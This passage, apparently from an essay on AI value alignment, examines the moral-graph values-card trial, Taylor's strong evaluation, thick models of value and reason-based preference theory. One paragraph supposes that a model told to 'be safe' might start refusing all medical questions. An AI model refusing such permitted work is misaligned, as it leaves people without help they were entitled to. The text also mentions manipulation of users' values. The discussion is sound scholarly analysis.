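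Participants also saw values from their own scenario mixed with values from the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply. They picked values from their own scenario 38.2 per cent of the time and values from the others 38.3 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that the cards generalise to new situations, but it could also mean that some cards are so agreeable that people would approve of them anywhere.

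The graph may also give weight to experience without anyone choosing the experts. The researchers found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the most common value among them was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers counted more people's votes, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The difference fits this idea, but the evidence is one value on one question, and the value came up in only 22 per cent of those conversations.

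The researchers didn't train a model in the trial. The paper explains how developers might train one, by looking up the highest-ranked value for each moment in a conversation and scoring answers by how well they fit that value's card. It also shows a conversation about a child who won't take his medication, between one of the researchers and GPT-4, which was instructed to choose suitable cards before replying. GPT-4's replies are more specific than those of a chatbot following general principles, but one conversation isn't enough to test the method. The 89.1 per cent approved of a way of collecting values, without having seen how a chatbot trained on the results would behave.

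### Strong evaluation

The filter on the cards comes from Charles Taylor, whose account of irreducibly social goods was discussed in the choir example. Klingefjord and colleagues draw on a 1977 essay in which he argues that, besides weighing how much they want things, people judge their options and the desires behind them as noble or mundane, profound or superficial. Taylor calls this strong evaluation. A woman can choose tea over coffee without it, but she uses it when she decides not to read her daughter's diary because doing so would be shabby.

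Strong evaluation directly challenges the idea that value is a quantity of satisfied desire. However much the mother wants to read the diary, she thinks the desire is unworthy. A preference model can record that she leaves the diary shut, but her word "shabby" explains why and also suggests what she would do with an unlocked phone. Klingefjord and colleagues turn this idea into a definition that an interviewer can use, in which values are criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental.

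The arrows also draw on Taylor. Of the two signs of improvement in the choir example, the corrected error comes from him and the broader value from Ruth Chang. The singers went through such a change themselves, over weeks of argument, while people in the trial judged a change in a fictional character. Klingefjord and colleagues think that participants can recognise moral progress they haven't lived through, and no doubt people sometimes can, since novels depend on it. But a strong evaluation also commits the person who makes it, which voting on a story does not. The researchers hope eventually to replace the invented stories with real ones.

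### Concepts, roles and structure

The moral graph is one of several proposals for giving machines more than rankings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages: *evaluate*, *commensurate* and *decide*. A person first judges the options separately by each concept that matters, such as health, beauty or fairness. She then combines these judgements into a ranking where she can, and finally acts on the ranking, even if it has gaps.

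Someone buying bread can easily weigh quality against price, so the second stage gives a complete ranking and an ordinary utility function is enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast this with a person who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may be clear about both judgements and still find no way to combine them. A model with separate stages can show that the difficulty is in combining the judgements, whereas a list of choices would show only that the person hesitated.

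The first stage is also harder than it looks. To tell whether an action was helpful, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action helped them do it, so a programmer can't treat helpfulness as a feature of an action, like length or price. Language models seem to have learned a lot about such concepts from text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use that knowledge in a more structured model, because they don't trust language models to reason well on their own.

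They also propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, as a doctor or a referee should, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, who still learns what the user wants but doesn't treat it as final. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about, for example, whether someone should become a lawyer or a clarinettist. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help harm others.

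On this standard, B looks like a better reply to Jane than A because it takes her aim seriously. But the standard relies partly on the words "grow" and "manipulate", and the difficulty with Jane and Tom was telling growth from manipulation. Roles can also be bad. A good plantation overseer met the standards of his role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that the enslaved people never agreed to those standards, which is true and important. But a standard that everyone accepts could still be a poor one, and someone would need to be able to say so.

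In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues grouped such ideas under the name "thick models of value". They want these models to guide institutions as well as machines, because a good machine can still do harm inside a badly directed company. In their example, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. Each figure is easier to compare than the one before, but is a poorer measure of connection.

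They are almost as critical of values written as plain text. Many developers now give a language model written principles, such as "be helpful", and rely on it to interpret them. Suppose a student asks such a model for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps him pass, refusing helps him learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers does some of each. "Be helpful" doesn't settle which is right. If developers add "but be safe" after something goes wrong, the model might start refusing all medical questions, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will. Slogans are also a problem, because someone who submits "Family Values" may have thought hard about child welfare or may just be showing which side he is on.

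Thick models are supposed to avoid this by limiting what can count as a value, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence. A model might accept only criteria that people see as part of living well, or only norms that a community actually practises. It might test whether a value holds up across many people and situations, or whether it improves on the value it replaces.

The criticism of plain text is fair when applied to short lists of principles. It is weaker against a long document that explains the purpose of each rule and what to do when rules conflict, because that document has structure too. A values card is also text that a language model has to interpret, although "Openings I can create for my conversation partner" leaves less room for interpretation than "be honest". Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical. These proposals also don't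 provide independent support for each other, because Zhi-Xuan and the three inventors of the moral graph were all core contributors to the 2025 paper.

### Who decides what counts as a value

Someone has to decide what belongs on a card, and in the trial the researchers chose the definition and wrote the instructions, and GPT-4 applied them. Participants had the final say over the wording, but only within the format.

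The format suits contemplation unusually well. If the woman were asked what she attends to when she reads Euclid, she could mention the step where he adds one and the moment when an argument she thought she knew turns out to work differently. A card could record both, and a household machine would learn far more from it than from a record of quiet evenings.

It suits religious obedience less well. Klingefjord and colleagues give "Follow the word of the religious leader" as an example of a rule and suggest, in participants' words, that the underlying value might be helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. Many people could welcome that card, including some who support abortion rights. But a believer who thinks God forbids abortion also thinks some options are closed to the girl, whatever she learns from those people, and the card omits this.

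He might still approve of the card, because he thinks the girl should talk to wise people. So his approval doesn't show that the card contains what he most wanted to say. Some of the agreement in the trial may have come from people discovering shared concerns beneath their slogans, and some from a format that had no room for what they disagreed about. The researchers accept that some conflicts have no balancing value, so one side wins and the other loses. They expected such conflicts to appear as cycles in the graph and found only one small cycle. But the graph would also have few cycles if the interviews had already removed the conflict.

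Shared purposes also fit this method awkwardly, because participants spoke to a chatbot alone and voted alone. Forty singers could each produce an excellent card about the *St John Passion* without anyone raising the point about the chorale that changed their minds. The interviewer asks what *you* attend to, whereas team reasoning starts from what *we* should do. A group could in principle build a moral graph through discussion, though it would need more than fifteen minutes.

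### Are votes on wisdom preferences again?

A participant who says that one value is wiser than another in a given situation has ranked two options. If a preference can be an all-things-considered judgement, this ranking is a preference. A developer could use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each value. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest training a reward model on answers ranked by the position of their values in the graph, which would bring back the method they wanted to improve on.

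The votes now compare values instead of answers, in a stated situation and with a stated reason for thinking that one value improves on the other. Anyone who objects to the outcome can trace it back to particular cards and votes and argue with them, which nobody can do with a reward model's score of 0.5. The question also invites people to set their own tastes aside, since they can admit that a value is wiser than the one they live by.

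But if Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right about ratings, raters who ask themselves which answer is more helpful are also setting their tastes aside. The moral graph therefore collects much the same kind of judgement as paired ratings but keeps more of it, which helps anyone who has to apply the results to a new case. The majority still isn't an authority on wisdom, because five thousand people can be as wrong as one, as Wolf remarks, and so can five hundred.

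The votes may also be unreliable because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Suppose 70 per cent of readers agree that someone became wiser by moving from reassurance to frankness. If 65 per cent of other readers would agree with an equally well-written story about moving from frankness to reassurance, the votes mostly measure the quality of the writing. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. Showing some participants the reverse story would be an easy way to find out.

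### Putting reasons into a preference model

Preference theorists can add the structure for reasons that Edelman and colleagues say preferences lack. In papers from 2013 onwards, Franz Dietrich and Christian List developed a theory of reason-based choice. In their theory, every option has many properties, but only some of them motivate a person at a given time. She compares two options by ranking the sets of motivating properties they have. Her motives can change, but her ranking of the possible sets stays the same.

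Suppose Jane ranks company with music above company with exercise, and company with exercise above company with neither. In September the music doesn't yet move her.

| | Motivating properties of a concert | Motivating properties of climbing | Jane prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | company | company, exercise | climbing |
| June | company, music | company, exercise | the concert |

In the model, her preference has reversed because a property of concerts that didn't matter to her before now does. Dietrich and List show that her preferences can be explained this way if they meet two main conditions. She must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. And if she starts to care about a property that neither of two options has, her preference between those two must stay the same.

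This is a good answer to the claim that a preference model can't represent reasons at all. As with redescribed outcomes, though, the model can predict choices only if the modeller fixes the list of properties beforehand. The properties are hard to learn from choices alone, since the nurse, the student and the retired teacher all clicked on A, but an interview could supply them. A values card is close to a list of motivating properties, so a designer could use cards to find out what people care about and ratings to learn how they weigh it.

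The reasons in such a model are those that move a person, whether or not they are good. Tom's new love of jingles would give him a table just like Jane's, so this model can't be used to tell growth from manipulation either. The moral graph at least records the public's answers on whether a person who had changed had become wiser, and Jane's friends and Tom's friends would probably answer differently.
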